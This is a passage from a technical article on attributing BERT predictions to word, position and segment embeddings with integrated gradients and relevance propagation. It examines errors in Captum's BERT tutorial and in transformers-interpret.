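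Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025) made this choice in *BiPETE* for a BERT-style model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from medical records. The tokens are codes for diagnoses, medications and laboratory tests. The model also encodes the order of a patient's visits and how many days ago each happened. For IG, Lee and colleagues replaced the codes with padding tokens but kept the original timing, so that scores would be consistent across records of different lengths. Changing the timing as well would have mixed the effect of having a diagnosis with the effect of when the visit happened.

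*Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) makes the argument in general form, for a model of gut bacteria that has no position vectors. Each token is the sum of a vector for a species and a vector for its abundance in the sample. Nelson's baseline keeps the species vector and replaces the abundance vector with the one learned for zero abundance. The species then gets an attribution of zero "by construction". Nelson stresses that this does not mean the species has no effect on the model's output. The species vector is present at every step of the path and affects every gradient. In preliminary runs, an all-zero baseline for the whole token gave substantially larger convergence deltas, but Nelson leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

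The parallel with BERT is close for positions. Every sample in Nelson's model has the same 1,662 species in different abundances, just as all texts of a given length have the same position ids with different words. It is weaker for segments. Two 15-token sentence pairs can have their boundaries in different places, so segment ids carry some information about the particular input.

### The case for scoring position

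BERT-style models depend heavily on position. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa-base from scratch on Wikipedia, one with position vectors and one without. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, was 4.3 with position vectors and 354.0 without them. BERT's output vectors also differ between segments. *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) found a significant difference, with an effect of about half a standard deviation. The paper notes that position vectors may contribute to it, since the second segment always comes later in the sequence.

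A word-only explanation gives no score to position and segment embeddings, so a reader may conclude that the prediction came from the words alone. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small attention layer whose output depends only on position, and shows that existing methods from a different family than IG give every token a score of zero. Word-only IG would also give zeros, because changing the words doesn't change the output. F(x) therefore equals F(x′), and the zeros satisfy completeness. These scores correctly show that the words had no effect, but they don't show that position determined the output.

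A high position score would not necessarily show that word order matters. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) found that BERT's position vectors vary in many more independent directions than those of GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, and suggests that BERT's may encode more than position. Wennberg and Henter describe BERT's position vectors as low-dimensional, but both findings can be right because their comparison is with word vectors. In bert-base-uncased, 8 directions account for half of the variation among position vectors, compared with 185 for word vectors. It remains unclear what else the position vectors might encode, but an IG position score would include it.

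### Relevance propagation with positions

*Revisiting LRP* is the fullest argument for scoring position. The method it revises, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, it divides the relevance of a value among the inputs that produced it. The rules aim at conservation, which means that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. As *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) puts it in a formula, the relevance scores of the input should add up to the output itself:

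$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i .$$

Bakish and colleagues redefine the input as a set of token-position pairs, so that relevance can go to a position as well as to a word. In models that add a learned position vector at the input, as BERT does, each token has one such vector. Many newer models instead use position inside the attention of every layer, and there each token gets a separate position entry per layer. For the addition at the input, the rule is, entry by entry,

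$$R(p_t) = p_t\,\frac{R(z_t)}{w_t + p_t + \varepsilon} ,$$

where z is the sum of the word vector *w* and the position vector *p*, and ε is a small constant that stabilises the division. Each vector's share of a coordinate's relevance is its share of the sum, which can be large when the two have opposite signs. If the word contributes 0.05 and the position −0.04, the sum is only 0.01, so the word gets five times the relevance and the position minus four times.

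When the word and position vectors both start at zero, IG multiplies each by the same *D*, so it divides its attributions in the same proportions as the addition rule. The addition rule therefore has the same weakness as the zero-vector baseline. Moving a shared component from the word table to the position table changes the position's share without changing any prediction.

The paper's Lemma 3.1 states that a method violates conservation if it disregards the relevance of the position vectors. The relevance of the summed vector equals the relevance of the word plus that of the position, so dropping the second term changes the total. Reporting the relevance of the undivided sum would also preserve the total, but it wouldn't separate words from positions. To show that the loss is not negligible, Bakish and colleagues measured the share of relevance that went to position in DeiT, a family of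 image classifiers. It was 16.75% for the Tiny model, 22.39% for Small and 9.22% for Base.

Such methods can also lose relevance at the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, and scoring position would not repair that loss. Bakish and colleagues built on AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that in an ablation on image models, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, while a simpler rule that treats the attention weights as constants kept 0.82.

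### Why the lemma does not carry over to integrated gradients

*LIG* (2026), which applies IG between the modules of a transformer, describes completeness as playing the same role there as conservation plays in LRP. But LRP has to distribute the whole output f(x), whereas IG distributes only F(x) − F(x′).

In the earlier example F(h) = h₁h₂ + h₂, the output was 9 and the word-only path gave the word 6, because the baseline output already included the position's own contribution of 3. LRP scores have to sum to the full 9, so if some of the relevance goes to position and the user discards it, the remaining scores sum to less than 9.

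In BERT too, vectors that stay fixed get no attribution, and the word attributions add up to the full difference in output. Lemma 3.1 is therefore no reason to think that the word-only IG total is missing anything. But as with the position-only attention layer, the difference F(x) − F(x′) may itself leave out something the reader wanted to know.

### What the tests found

Bakish and colleagues tested whether adding position relevance improves the ranking of tokens. For text, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on IMDB film reviews and compared AttnLRP, position relevance alone, and the two combined. They used two tasks. Generation builds a text up from its most relevant tokens, and pruning removes the least relevant tokens first. Better rankings have a higher area under the activation curve (AUAC) and a lower AU-MSE, which measures the squared error in the model's output.

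| Method | Generation, AUAC | Generation, AU-MSE | Pruning, AUAC | Pruning, AU-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Combined | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |

The combination did best on all four measures, and position alone came surprisingly close to AttnLRP. The results were less consistent with a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMA. Position alone had the lowest error in both tasks, and in pruning the combination did slightly worse than AttnLRP, at 4.082 against 4.030. With LLaMA-3 8B and no fine-tuning, the combination raised AUAC in the generation task from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-token prediction.

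These results provide little evidence about BERT. LLaMA applies position by rotating vectors inside the attention of every layer, and the method collects position relevance from all these layers, counting only positive contributions. Without this mechanism, AUAC for LLaMA-2 fell to 0.759 in generation and 0.758 in pruning, below AttnLRP in both. BERT adds its position vectors once, so it has no series of layers from which to collect position relevance.

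DeiT, the closest case, cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds a learned position vector before the first layer. The tests on DeiT mask between 10% and 90% of the image and measure the model's accuracy. If an explanation is good, accuracy should stay high when the least relevant patches are masked first (negative perturbation) and drop when the most relevant ones are masked first (positive perturbation). The table gives results for explanations of the predicted class and of the target class.

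| Model | Method | Negative, predicted (higher is better) | Negative, target (higher is better) | Positive, predicted (lower is better) | Positive, target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttnLRP | 52.185 | 47.516 | 10.784 | 8.032 |
| Base | Combined | 54.970 | 50.174 | 9.918 | 9.237 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 50.662 | 45.105 | 10.511 | 9.761 |
| Small | Combined | 53.482 | 47.948 | 9.135 | 8.477 |
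| Tiny | AttnLRP | 43.832 | 37.499 | 2.796 | 2.503 |
| Tiny | Combined | 50.126 | 42.567 | 3.579 | 3.214 |

Adding position helped in every negative test, by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. In the positive tests, it made results worse in three of six comparisons, both of those for Tiny and the target-class one for Base. Position relevance thus seems more useful for identifying patches the model can do without than for finding the few that matter most. This fits the heatmaps, where position relevance spreads over a whole animal while AttnLRP highlights isolated patches. Adding position also somewhat increased the maps' overlap with the labelled object, from 50.1 to 51.4 for Base and from 52.85 to 55.92 for Tiny on a standard measure.

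It is reasonable to want an explanation of an image to cover the whole object, and neighbouring patches usually belong together. Neighbouring words are less alike, so in "not a good film" the explanation should distinguish "not" from "a". The DeiT tests also rank patches by the sum of their content and position scores. They can show that the sum ranks patches better, but not whether the method divided the relevance correctly between the two. That leaves open whether a separate position score for BERT, from LRP or from IG, would measure the relevance of position.

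## How do Captum and its BERT tutorial implement the options?

In Captum, the user chooses among these paths by naming a module of the network. For models that take token ids, Captum's help pages recommend attributing to "the embedding output", which in BERT could mean the output of the word table or of the whole embedding module. Captum's BERT tutorial uses the whole module and then all three tables in Part 1, and the word table alone in Part 2.

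### What happens in a call

`LayerIntegratedGradients`, Captum's class for LIG, takes a module and a function that runs the model and returns the number to explain. Its `attribute` method takes that function's arguments in two groups. Arguments in `inputs` can each have a baseline, while those in `additional_forward_args` keep their real values. Captum then follows the LIG procedure described earlier. It first records the module's output on the input and on the baseline, using the same additional arguments both times. For each point on the line between the two outputs, it runs the model on the real input again with a hook on the module, which is a function that PyTorch calls whenever the module runs. The hook replaces the module's output with the interpolated values.

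Position and segment vectors stay fixed on a word-only path because these runs use the real input. With the hook on the word table, BERT still looks up those vectors from the real ids and adds them to the interpolated word vectors, so Captum needs no special code to hold them fixed. With the hook on the whole embedding module, BERT does its usual lookups, addition and normalisation, and then the hook discards the result.

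By default, Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 points instead of the equal steps described earlier. The points lie closer together near the two ends of the path, and each gradient has its own weight in the average. With 50 points, the integral is exact for polynomials of degree 99 or less. Captum runs all the points through the model in one batch unless the user sets a smaller batch size to save memory. If the user asks for the convergence delta, Captum runs the model twice more, once on the input and once on the baseline. The total is then five calls to the user's function, four on a single input and one on all 50 points.

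With `multiply_by_inputs` turned off, Captum returns the average gradient *D* without multiplying it by the displacement. A joint run on the three tables would then return the same grid of numbers three times. This is an easy check that word and position scores differ only in their displacements.

### Four modules to choose from

If `f` is the user's function, these calls set up the four options:

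```python
emb = model.bert.embeddings

# word vectors only
LayerIntegratedGradients(f, emb.word_embeddings)

# word, position and segment vectors in one run
LayerIntegratedGradients(f, [emb.word_embeddings,
                             emb.position_embeddings,
                             emb.token_type_embeddings])

# raw sum (set attribute_to_layer_input=True in attribute())
LayerIntegratedGradients(f, emb.LayerNorm)

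# normalised sum
LayerIntegratedGradients(f, emb)
```

For a matched baseline, the user passes the word ids in `inputs` and puts the position ids, segment ids and attention mask in `additional_forward_args`. To give the baseline other position or segment ids, the user moves those ids to `inputs` and supplies a baseline for each. What this changes depends on the module:

| Module | Path | Effect of other position or segment ids in the baseline |
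|---|---|---|
| Word table | Word vectors only | None on the scores, but the convergence delta becomes misleading |
| List of three tables | All three lookups together | Position and segment vectors move and get scores |
| Input of `LayerNorm` | Raw sum | The path starts from a different raw sum |
| Whole embedding module | Normalised sum | The path starts from a different normalised sum |

When given a list of modules, Captum returns attributions in the order of the list, while `inputs` follows the order of the arguments in the user's function. The two orders can differ, so it's easy to mistake position scores for segment scores. The setting `attribute_to_layer_input` applies to the whole list, so one run can't combine the output of one module with the input of another. The list also can't contain both the word table and the whole embedding module, because the hook on the module would overwrite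 everything that came from the word table, and the interpolated word vectors would no longer reach the prediction.

### Part 1 with the whole embedding module

Part 1 of Captum's tutorial uses BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD, a data set of questions about short texts. Each answer is a stretch of the text, so the model gives every token separate scores for being the start and the end of the answer. The question is "What is important to us?" and the text is "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The input has 26 tokens, including [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens. The model correctly picks "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds", which runs from position 13 to position 23, with a probability of 0.72 for the start and 0.73 for the end.

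The function being explained returns the highest start score (or end score) among all tokens. On the real input, the highest start score belongs to "to" at position 13, but elsewhere on the path it may belong to another token. The attributions therefore add up to the change in the maximum, which may differ from the change in the score of "to". Having the function return the score at position 13 would avoid this.

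The tutorial first attributes the model's predictions to the whole embedding module. Its baseline keeps [CLS] and both copies of [SEP] and replaces the other 23 tokens with [PAD]. The attention mask is all ones, so the model can attend to the padding. The tutorial passes position and segment ids as additional arguments and keeps them at their real values. This is a path through the normalised sum with a matched baseline. Captum's developers conclude that, for the start of the answer, the model focuses mainly on "what" and "important" in the question and slightly on "to us" in the text. For the end, they point to the high score of "kinds".

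### Part 1 with three tables

The tutorial then presents another way to compute attributions for the embedding layers, using the three embedding tables. The code changes the baseline as well as the path. It passes word, segment and position ids as inputs and uses the zero-id baseline, which sets every token's position and segment to 0 but keeps the same baseline words as before.

For each table, the tutorial prints the five tokens with the highest signed scores, so a token with a large negative score can't appear. Numbers in brackets are positions. The segment columns below have no scores, for a reason explained later.

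| Rank | Start: words | Start: segments | Start: positions | End: words | End: segments | End: positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it (8), 0.41 | comma (15) | ##power (17), 0.50 | kinds (23), 0.49 | and (18) | kinds (23), 0.85 |
| 2 | comma (15), 0.40 | of (21) | it (8), 0.32 | comma (15), 0.34 | [SEP] (25) | humans (20), 0.23 |
| 3 | important (3), 0.35 | include (14) | humans (20), 0.26 | it (8), 0.33 | [SEP] (7) | full stop (24), 0.17 |
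| 4 | to (13), 0.29 | em (16) | us (12), 0.26 | of (21), 0.29 | of (21) | to (4), 0.17 |
| 5 | us (5), 0.23 | and (18) | to (13), 0.22 | ? (6), 0.25 | comma (15) | of (21), 0.14 |

The numbers in the tutorial's segment columns are the word scores. The code that builds the tables takes the names and positions of the top tokens from the segment results but the values from the word results, so the word and segment columns contain the same five numbers for the start, and likewise for the end. The segment columns list the tokens in the right order, but the actual segment scores don't appear anywhere in the tutorial.

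A different mistake affects the model's input. The code assigns positions 0 to 6 to segment 0 because the question has six tokens. But [CLS] occupies position 0, so the question ends at position 6 and its [SEP], at position 7, falls in segment 1. BERT's convention puts that [SEP] in segment 0. The model still finds the right answer, but the error shows in the segment ranking for the end, where this [SEP] comes third. With the correct id, its segment vector would have been the same in the input and the baseline, so its segment score would have been exactly zero.

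The zero-id baseline also explains why the segment embeddings focus more on the text than on the question, which the tutorial's commentary presents as a finding. [CLS] and the six question tokens are in segment 0 at both ends of the path, so the baseline forces their segment scores to zero. Only the other 19 tokens can have nonzero segment scores.

Some of the commentary doesn't match the tables printed above it. For the start of the answer, it lists "em", "##power", "what" and "?" among the tokens with high word scores, but none is in the top five. For segments, it names "important", "em" and "to", but only "em" is in the table. The developers probably wrote the text about an earlier run and then reran the code with another model. The notebook asks readers to fine-tune their own model and fill in its path. The printed tables are the better record of what this code produced.

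The position scores have the weaknesses of the zero-id baseline described earlier. This model is a fine-tuned BERT-base, and Luo and colleagues found extreme values in BERT-base's position-0 vector. Fine-tuning may have changed those values somewhat, but the 0.85 for "kinds" probably still includes some effect of removing them from that token.

### Embedding the same text twice

After the tables, Part 1 computes the conductance of each of BERT's 12 layers to follow each token's attribution through the network. The code first runs the embedding module on the input and on the zero-id baseline, which produces two grids of normalised sums. It then passes these grids to the model through `inputs_embeds`, an argument that accepts vectors in place of word ids.

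But in the code from Hugging Face, as noted earlier, supplying vectors replaces only the word lookup. The tutorial's function doesn't pass on any position or segment ids either, so the model adds the vectors for the real positions and for segment 0, then normalises again. The vectors that reach the first layer are therefore

$$N\big(N(w + p + g) + p + g_0\big)$$

for the input and

$$N\big(N(w' + p_0 + g_0) + p + g_0\big)$$

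for the baseline, where *p*₀ and *g*₀ are the vectors of position 0 and segment 0. A correct calculation would send N(w + p + g) and N(w′ + p₀ + g₀) straight to the first layer.

The second addition also puts the real positions back into the baseline, where the zero ids are supposed to remove word order. The effect depends on the vectors' lengths. Before the learned scale γ is applied, a normalised vector has a length of about 27.7, while BERT-base's word vectors have an average length of 1.41. If its position vectors are roughly as long as its word vectors, and γ doesn't shrink the normalised vectors drastically, adding a position vector again changes their direction only slightly. The second normalisation may matter more, because it applies γ and β again.

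The tutorial doesn't compare this calculation with the correct one, so it's unclear how much the error changes its heat maps. In these maps, "what" gains attribution from layer 1 to layer 9 when the model predicts the start of the answer, and "em" scores very high in the last three layers. Anyone who wants to rely on the maps could at least run the model on the doubly embedded input and check whether it still picks the same answer.

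### Part 2 and the older wrapper

Part 2 is mainly about attention weights, which in BERT are often high for [SEP] and for a token's attention to itself. Captum's developers argue that attributions for the weights are more informative than the weights alone. Part 2 also repeats the layer-by-layer analysis, this time with code that embeds the text only once. The code looks up word vectors for the input and for the baseline of [PAD] tokens, passes them through `inputs_embeds`, and supplies the real position and segment ids separately. BERT then adds the position and segment vectors itself, so this is a word-only path with a matched baseline.

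The function that returns the word vectors is still misleadingly called `construct_whole_bert_embeddings`. It still accepts the all-zero position and segment ids that the notebook prepares for the baseline, but doesn't use them. Part 2 reuses the helper function that assigns the segments, so the first [SEP] is again in segment 1.

The tutorial presents the new heat maps as a reminder of those in Part 1, but the descriptions differ. In Part 2, the attribution of "what" rises until layer 10 instead of layer 9. The commentary no longer mentions "em", and it singles out "important" for its very high scores in layers 5 and 6. For the end of the answer, both parts report high scores for "kinds" in the last two layers, and Part 2 adds "humans". These differences can't be credited to holding position fixed alone, because Part 2 also removes the double embedding and the developers may have used a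 different fine-tuned model.

Part 2 gets its word vectors from an older Captum tool, `configure_interpretable_embedding_layer`. According to Captum's source code, this function replaces an embedding layer in the model with a wrapper that returns its input unchanged, so the user can pass vectors where the model normally takes ids. The wrapper's `indices_to_embeddings` method looks up the vectors for word ids. The user can then apply plain IG to the vectors, without the hooks of LIG. The user has to restore the original layer afterwards, because the model can't turn word ids into vectors while the wrapper is in place.

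As with LIG, the choice of layer determines the path. Wrapping the word embedding table gives a path that varies only the word embeddings. Wrapping the whole embedding module replaces that module, so the user can supply finished embeddings and BERT adds nothing to them.

This method stopped working with later versions of the Transformers library. In a GitHub thread from early 2021, a user traces the failure to a line that reads the input's shape as two dimensions, the number of texts and the number of tokens. A grid of vectors has a third dimension, so the program stops with the error "too many values to unpack". Part 2 avoids the problem by using the wrapper only for the lookup and passing the vectors through `inputs_embeds`, which the library accepts.

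Another participant in the thread posted a workaround and recommended it over the wrapper whenever possible. It passes the output of BERT's whole embedding module to the model as `inputs_embeds`. This repeats the mistake from Part 1, because the model then adds position and segment vectors and normalises a second time. The participant was computing plain gradients rather than IG, but the double embedding affects those too. A Captum maintainer wrote in the same thread that the tutorial's conductance section would need a fix, and perhaps the double embedding came in with that fix. Finished embeddings are the correct input for a wrapper around the whole module, but not for `inputs_embeds`. The code would have looked almost the same before and after the fix, and it runs without an error message.

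### Scores that did not add up

In 2020 a user compared the tutorial's two ways of scoring how much the word "what" contributed to predicting the start of the answer. According to Lightrun's copy of the thread, the score was 0.3861 for the whole embedding module, but 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07 for the word, segment and position embeddings, which add up to only 0.08. The user asked whether this difference was expected.

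The scores that the tutorial prints for different embedding tables can't be compared or added directly, partly because it scales each table's scores separately. A helper function sums the 768 attributions of each token, then divides the 26 token scores by the length of their vector, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the vector of word scores has length 10 and the vector of position scores has length 2, a printed word score of 0.02 stands for an attribution of 0.2, and a printed position score of 0.07 stands for 0.14. The word would have contributed more, even though its printed score is lower. The scores for the whole module have yet another divisor.

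The same applies to the top-five tables. For the end of the answer, "kinds" has a position score of 0.85 and a word score of 0.49, which means that it accounts for 72% of the sum of squared position scores (0.85²) and 24% of the sum of squared word scores. The tables don't show which sum is larger, so we can't conclude from these scores that the position of "kinds" mattered more than the word. The tutorial's printed totals of 1.43 and 2.00 for the whole module are also sums taken after the division, so they can't be used to check completeness.

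Even without the division, the numbers would probably not have matched. In the current code, the path for the whole module begins after layer normalisation and has a matched baseline, while the path for the three tables begins before layer normalisation and uses zero ids in its baseline. Different baselines change the total, and layer normalisation can change how the total is split between tokens, as shown earlier. The user's set-up also differed somewhat from the current one. With a zero-id baseline, the segment score for "what" would be exactly zero, not −0.01, because "what" is in segment 0 in both the input and the baseline.

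The maintainer who replied suggested looking at layer normalisation and dropout, and attributing to the input of the `LayerNorm` module. Dropout is off at evaluation, so it can't be the cause. The `LayerNorm` suggestion is right but incomplete, because the three scores add up to the score for the raw sum only if the user also attributes to the three tables together, uses the same baseline ids in both calls and leaves out the division. The user never reported trying it, and wrote in March 2021 that they were no longer investigating.

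### Position scores that came out as NaN

In another GitHub thread that Lightrun copied, a different user got sensible scores from the word table but only NaN ("not a number") from the position and segment tables. Dividing zero by zero produces NaN. The tutorial's helper function does this when all the scores are zero, because it divides them by the length of their vector.

All position scores are zero whenever the position ids are the same in both runs. This happens if the user hooks the position table but passes only word ids in `inputs`. BERT then numbers the positions 0, 1, 2, ... for both the baseline and the input, so the table returns the same vectors and the displacement is zero. The user had been testing with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and found that it doesn't accept position or segment ids, so the user couldn't give the baseline different ones. After a maintainer pointed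 out that `inputs` can hold several arguments, the user reported that this worked.

NaN can also appear when the call is correct. For a single text, all segment ids are 0, so a zero-id baseline makes every segment score zero, and the helper function divides by zero again. In both cases, NaN means that the embeddings did not change between the baseline and the input. It doesn't show whether the model uses position or segment information. It would be better if the function skipped the division when the score vector has zero length and printed the zeros.

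### A convergence delta that more steps cannot shrink

Most users will take a large convergence delta as a sign of a poorly approximated integral. Captum's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes the delta as an approximation error and suggests more steps if it's large. This works only if the output difference in the delta belongs to the path that Captum actually followed. The two can come apart because Captum's code for the delta doesn't use the path. It runs the model on the complete input and the complete baseline and computes

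$$\delta = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big) .$$

Suppose the user hooks only the word table but passes position and segment ids in `inputs`, with zeros as their baselines. Along the path, BERT uses the real position and segment ids at every point, so the attributions add up to G(w + p + g) − G(w′ + p + g). When Captum computes the delta, it runs the baseline with the zero ids and gets G(w′ + p′ + g′). Apart from the integration error, what remains is

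$$\delta = G(w' + p' + g') - G(w' + p + g) .$$

This expression doesn't include the number of steps. In the earlier example with F(h) = h₁h₂ + h₂, the word-only path gave the word a score of 6. If the user also sets the position to zero in the baseline, the output difference is 9 − 0 = 9, so the delta is 6 − 9 = −3 for any number of steps.

The word scores are still correct. They are identical to those from a run with a matched baseline, because the word table's output doesn't depend on position or segment ids. Only the comparison is wrong. The user can fix it by moving the position and segment ids to `additional_forward_args`, so that Captum uses the real ones for both the input and the baseline. If the position and segment vectors were meant to change along the path, the user can instead hook all three tables or the whole embedding module.

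The attention mask causes the same problem in a form that hooking the whole embedding module doesn't solve. The mask never passes through that module. It goes directly to the attention in each layer, so the path always uses the mask of the real input. If *m* is that mask, *m*′ the baseline's mask, *u*′ the baseline's normalised sum and *H* the rest of the network, the delta contains the constant gap

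$$H(u', m') - H(u', m) .$$

One Captum user seems to have run into this with a model based on DistilBERT. The user hooked the whole embedding module and passed the attention mask as an input with its own baseline. The baseline text contained only opening, closing and padding tokens. The delta was −0.001, but it became 0.387 when the user swapped the input and the baseline. Neither value changed when the user increased the number of steps from 300 to 900.

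Something outside the embedding module must have differed between the two directions, and the mask is the obvious candidate. Poor integration can't explain these numbers. Captum's default points are symmetric about the middle of the path, so a run in the opposite direction uses the same points, with the sign of every displacement and of the output difference reversed. If the rest of the model were the same in both runs, the delta would have changed only in sign, from −0.001 to 0.001. Dropout is also an unlikely cause, because its random variation would have shifted the values when the user changed the number of steps.

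The sizes of the two deltas fit as well. Suppose the baseline's mask hides its padding, as masks normally do. In the original direction, the gap is the difference between a row of hidden padding tokens and a row of visible ones, which could easily be small. After the swap, the path uses the baseline's mask throughout, and the gap becomes

$$H(u, m) - H(u, m') ,$$

where *u* is the normalised sum of the real text. This compares the model's output on the full text with its output when the mask hides nearly all of it, so a difference of 0.387 would be no surprise. The user didn't post the masks, so this remains an inference, but printing them would settle it.

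Users can also create such a gap without choosing a baseline for the mask. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why do captum's perturbation and IG treat input & target differently?*, a user passes word ids, attention mask and segment ids as inputs and gives no baseline, so Captum fills in zeros for all three. The user didn't request a delta, but computing one would have required a baseline run with an all-zero mask, which the model never uses on the path. Both parts of Captum's tutorial avoid this by passing the mask as an additional argument.

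## Which option do other libraries and tutorials use?

Captum lets users choose the module. In tools built for Hugging Face models, the module is usually preset, and most of these tools don't score position and segment vectors. This is often because the models accept word vectors as input and add the position and segment vectors internally. The tools' documentation seldom discusses whether position should have a score.

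### What `inputs_embeds` takes

In the original BERT paper, "input embeddings" means the sum of the word, position and segment vectors. In Hugging Face's code, nearly the same words mean the word vectors alone. For a BERT model in PyTorch, the method `get_input_embeddings()` returns the word table, and the argument `inputs_embeds` expects vectors from that table. These two calls therefore give the same prediction:

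```python
model(input_ids=ids, token_type_ids=segments, attention_mask=mask)

vectors = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids)
model(inputs_embeds=vectors, token_type_ids=segments, attention_mask=mask)
```

As noted earlier, BERT skips only the word lookup in the second call. A tool that interpolates `vectors` therefore follows the word-only path, even if its documentation describes attributing the prediction to the "input embeddings". The tool must still pass on the segment ids, because BERT assigns every token to segment 0 by default, which is wrong for a sentence pair.

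Running both calls and comparing the outputs is a quick way to test a tool's code. The outputs agree up to rounding if the vectors come from the word table, but normally differ if they come from the whole embedding module. The conductance code in Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, the notebook for Part 1 of the tutorial, would fail this test because of the double embedding described earlier.

Some code tracks gradients past the word vectors, back to one-hot vectors. Dibia's *How to Explain HuggingFace BERT for Question Answering NLP Models*, for example, turns each token id into a vector with a 1 at that id and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this vector by the word table to get the token's row, then passes that row as `inputs_embeds` and supplies the segment ids separately.

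The tutorial is about gradients, but the same construction would work for IG and would give the same token scores as the word-only path. Let *o* and *o′* be the one-hot vectors of the real word and the baseline word, and let *E* be the word table, so that w = oE. Multiplication by *E* is linear, so a straight line from *o′* to *o* becomes a straight line from *w′* to *w*. If *D* is the average gradient with respect to the word vector, the attributions of all vocabulary entries add up to

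$$\sum_v (o_v - o'_v) \sum_d E_{vd}\,D_d = \sum_d (w_d - w'_d)\,D_d ,$$

which is the word-only score. Only two entries can be nonzero. The real word gets w · D, and the baseline word gets −w′ · D. A user who reports only the entry for the real word would therefore leave out the baseline's part, and the scores would no longer satisfy completeness unless the baseline vector is zero.

### Word vectors in transformers-interpret

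Charles Pierse's package transformers-interpret runs Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) on Hugging Face models with two lines of code. In March 2021, Pierse asked Captum's developers why anyone would attribute to BERT's whole embedding module when they could use the word embedding table. His question appears in Lightrun's copy of the thread about position scores that came out as NaN.

Around the same time, version 0.1.11 of the package made `get_input_embeddings()` the default for classifiers. The release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of transformers-interpret*, correctly describe this as attributing to the word embeddings only. The stated reason is that `get_input_embeddings()` makes the package compatible with more architectures, because Hugging Face models share this method but their embedding modules differ in name and content. The notes contain no argument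 that word-only scores explain a prediction better.

In *Transformers Interpret*, the baseline for classification keeps [CLS] and [SEP], so both score 0.0 in the README on PyPI for version 0.10.0. Users can change the number of steps, which is 50 by default, and, since version 0.2.0, the embedding table. Setting `embedding_type` to 0 gives word scores, and 1 gives position scores. The release notes list no value for segments.

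Position scores are available only if the model accepts position ids as an argument, which the package checks by inspecting the signature of the model's forward function. BERT accepts them, but DistilBERT, the model in the README's first example, does not.

The notes for version 0.2.0 include an example with both settings. The model is a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews, and the text is "This was a really good film I enjoyed it a lot":

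| Token | Word score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| This | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| was | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| a | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| really | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| good | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| film | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| I | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| enjoyed | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| it | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| lot | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The squares of the scores add up to 1 in each run, so the package evidently scales each list separately, like the helper function in Captum's tutorial. The two columns therefore can't be compared, and they don't show that the position of "was" mattered more than any word.

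Pierse later discovered that the package had been giving RoBERTa models incorrect position ids, and version 0.8.1 stopped passing them. Both columns in the example were therefore computed with the wrong positions, which may also be why "good" has a negative score in a favourable review.

### The baseline ids in transformers-interpret

According to the notes for version 0.8.1, the package creates reference ids for words, positions and segments. If only the word table is hooked, the position and segment reference ids don't affect the word scores. But if the package still passes them to Captum as baselines, the convergence delta will include the constant gap described earlier.

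The package also rebuilds the segment ids of the real input, and it seems to get one wrong. In *Text attribution fails for XLM-Roberta models* on GitHub, a user quotes the function responsible. The function takes the separator's index, assigns segment 0 to every token up to and including that index, and assigns segment 1 to the rest. It assigns segment 0 to every baseline token. For a single text, the last token should be the separator, so all the ids should be 0, but the user found that the last token had segment 1.

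This can happen only if the function received an index that was too small, as in Captum's tutorial. XLM-RoBERTa has no vector for segment 1, so the program stops with the error "index out of range in self". The same ids would cause no error in BERT, which has a vector for segment 1. BERT would process a single review with its final [SEP] in segment 1, and the package would explain a prediction that might differ slightly from the one the user gets by calling the model directly. The fix proposed in the thread sets all segment ids to 0 for XLM-RoBERTa but does not change the code for BERT.

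### A different treatment for question answering

Version 0.3.1 added an explainer for question-answering models, and Pierse labelled it experimental. According to the release note, Pierse could obtain "the average attributions for three embedding types combined" for some models but not for others, so the default was word attributions. Pierse was not satisfied with that default because "position ids and token type ids play a big role" in question answering.

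The README for version 0.10.0 suggests that the default path changes more than the word vectors. Its example asks "What is natural language processing ?" about a short passage, and the first [SEP] has a score of −0.096 for the start of the answer. If the baseline keeps [SEP], as it does for classifiers, that score would be zero on a word-only path. The position vectors, the segment vectors or both therefore probably changed along the path. The score of 0.0 for [CLS] suggests a zero-id baseline. No later release note mentions a change of default. A user who relied on the note for version 0.3.1 would interpret these scores as word scores.

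This output could have come from either a path through the whole embedding module or the average that Pierse described. If the average comes from a joint run on the three tables, it equals a third of the attribution to the raw sum. Dividing the token scores by the norm of their vector then removes the factor of a third.

The start scores in the README also rule out one kind of average, because their squares add up to 1. If the package had scaled the word, position and segment scores separately and then averaged them, the squares would add up to less than 1, unless all three lists were identical or the package scaled the average again. The printed scores don't show which of the remaining methods the package uses. With either one, the score for "what", 0.918, combines the effect of the word with the effect of moving it away from position 0.

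Pierse's reason for the different treatment is weaker than it looks. Segment embeddings can help a question-answering model tell the question from the passage, but they still do this when only the word embeddings vary along the path. The segment embeddings would need to vary only if the user wanted to know what they contribute.

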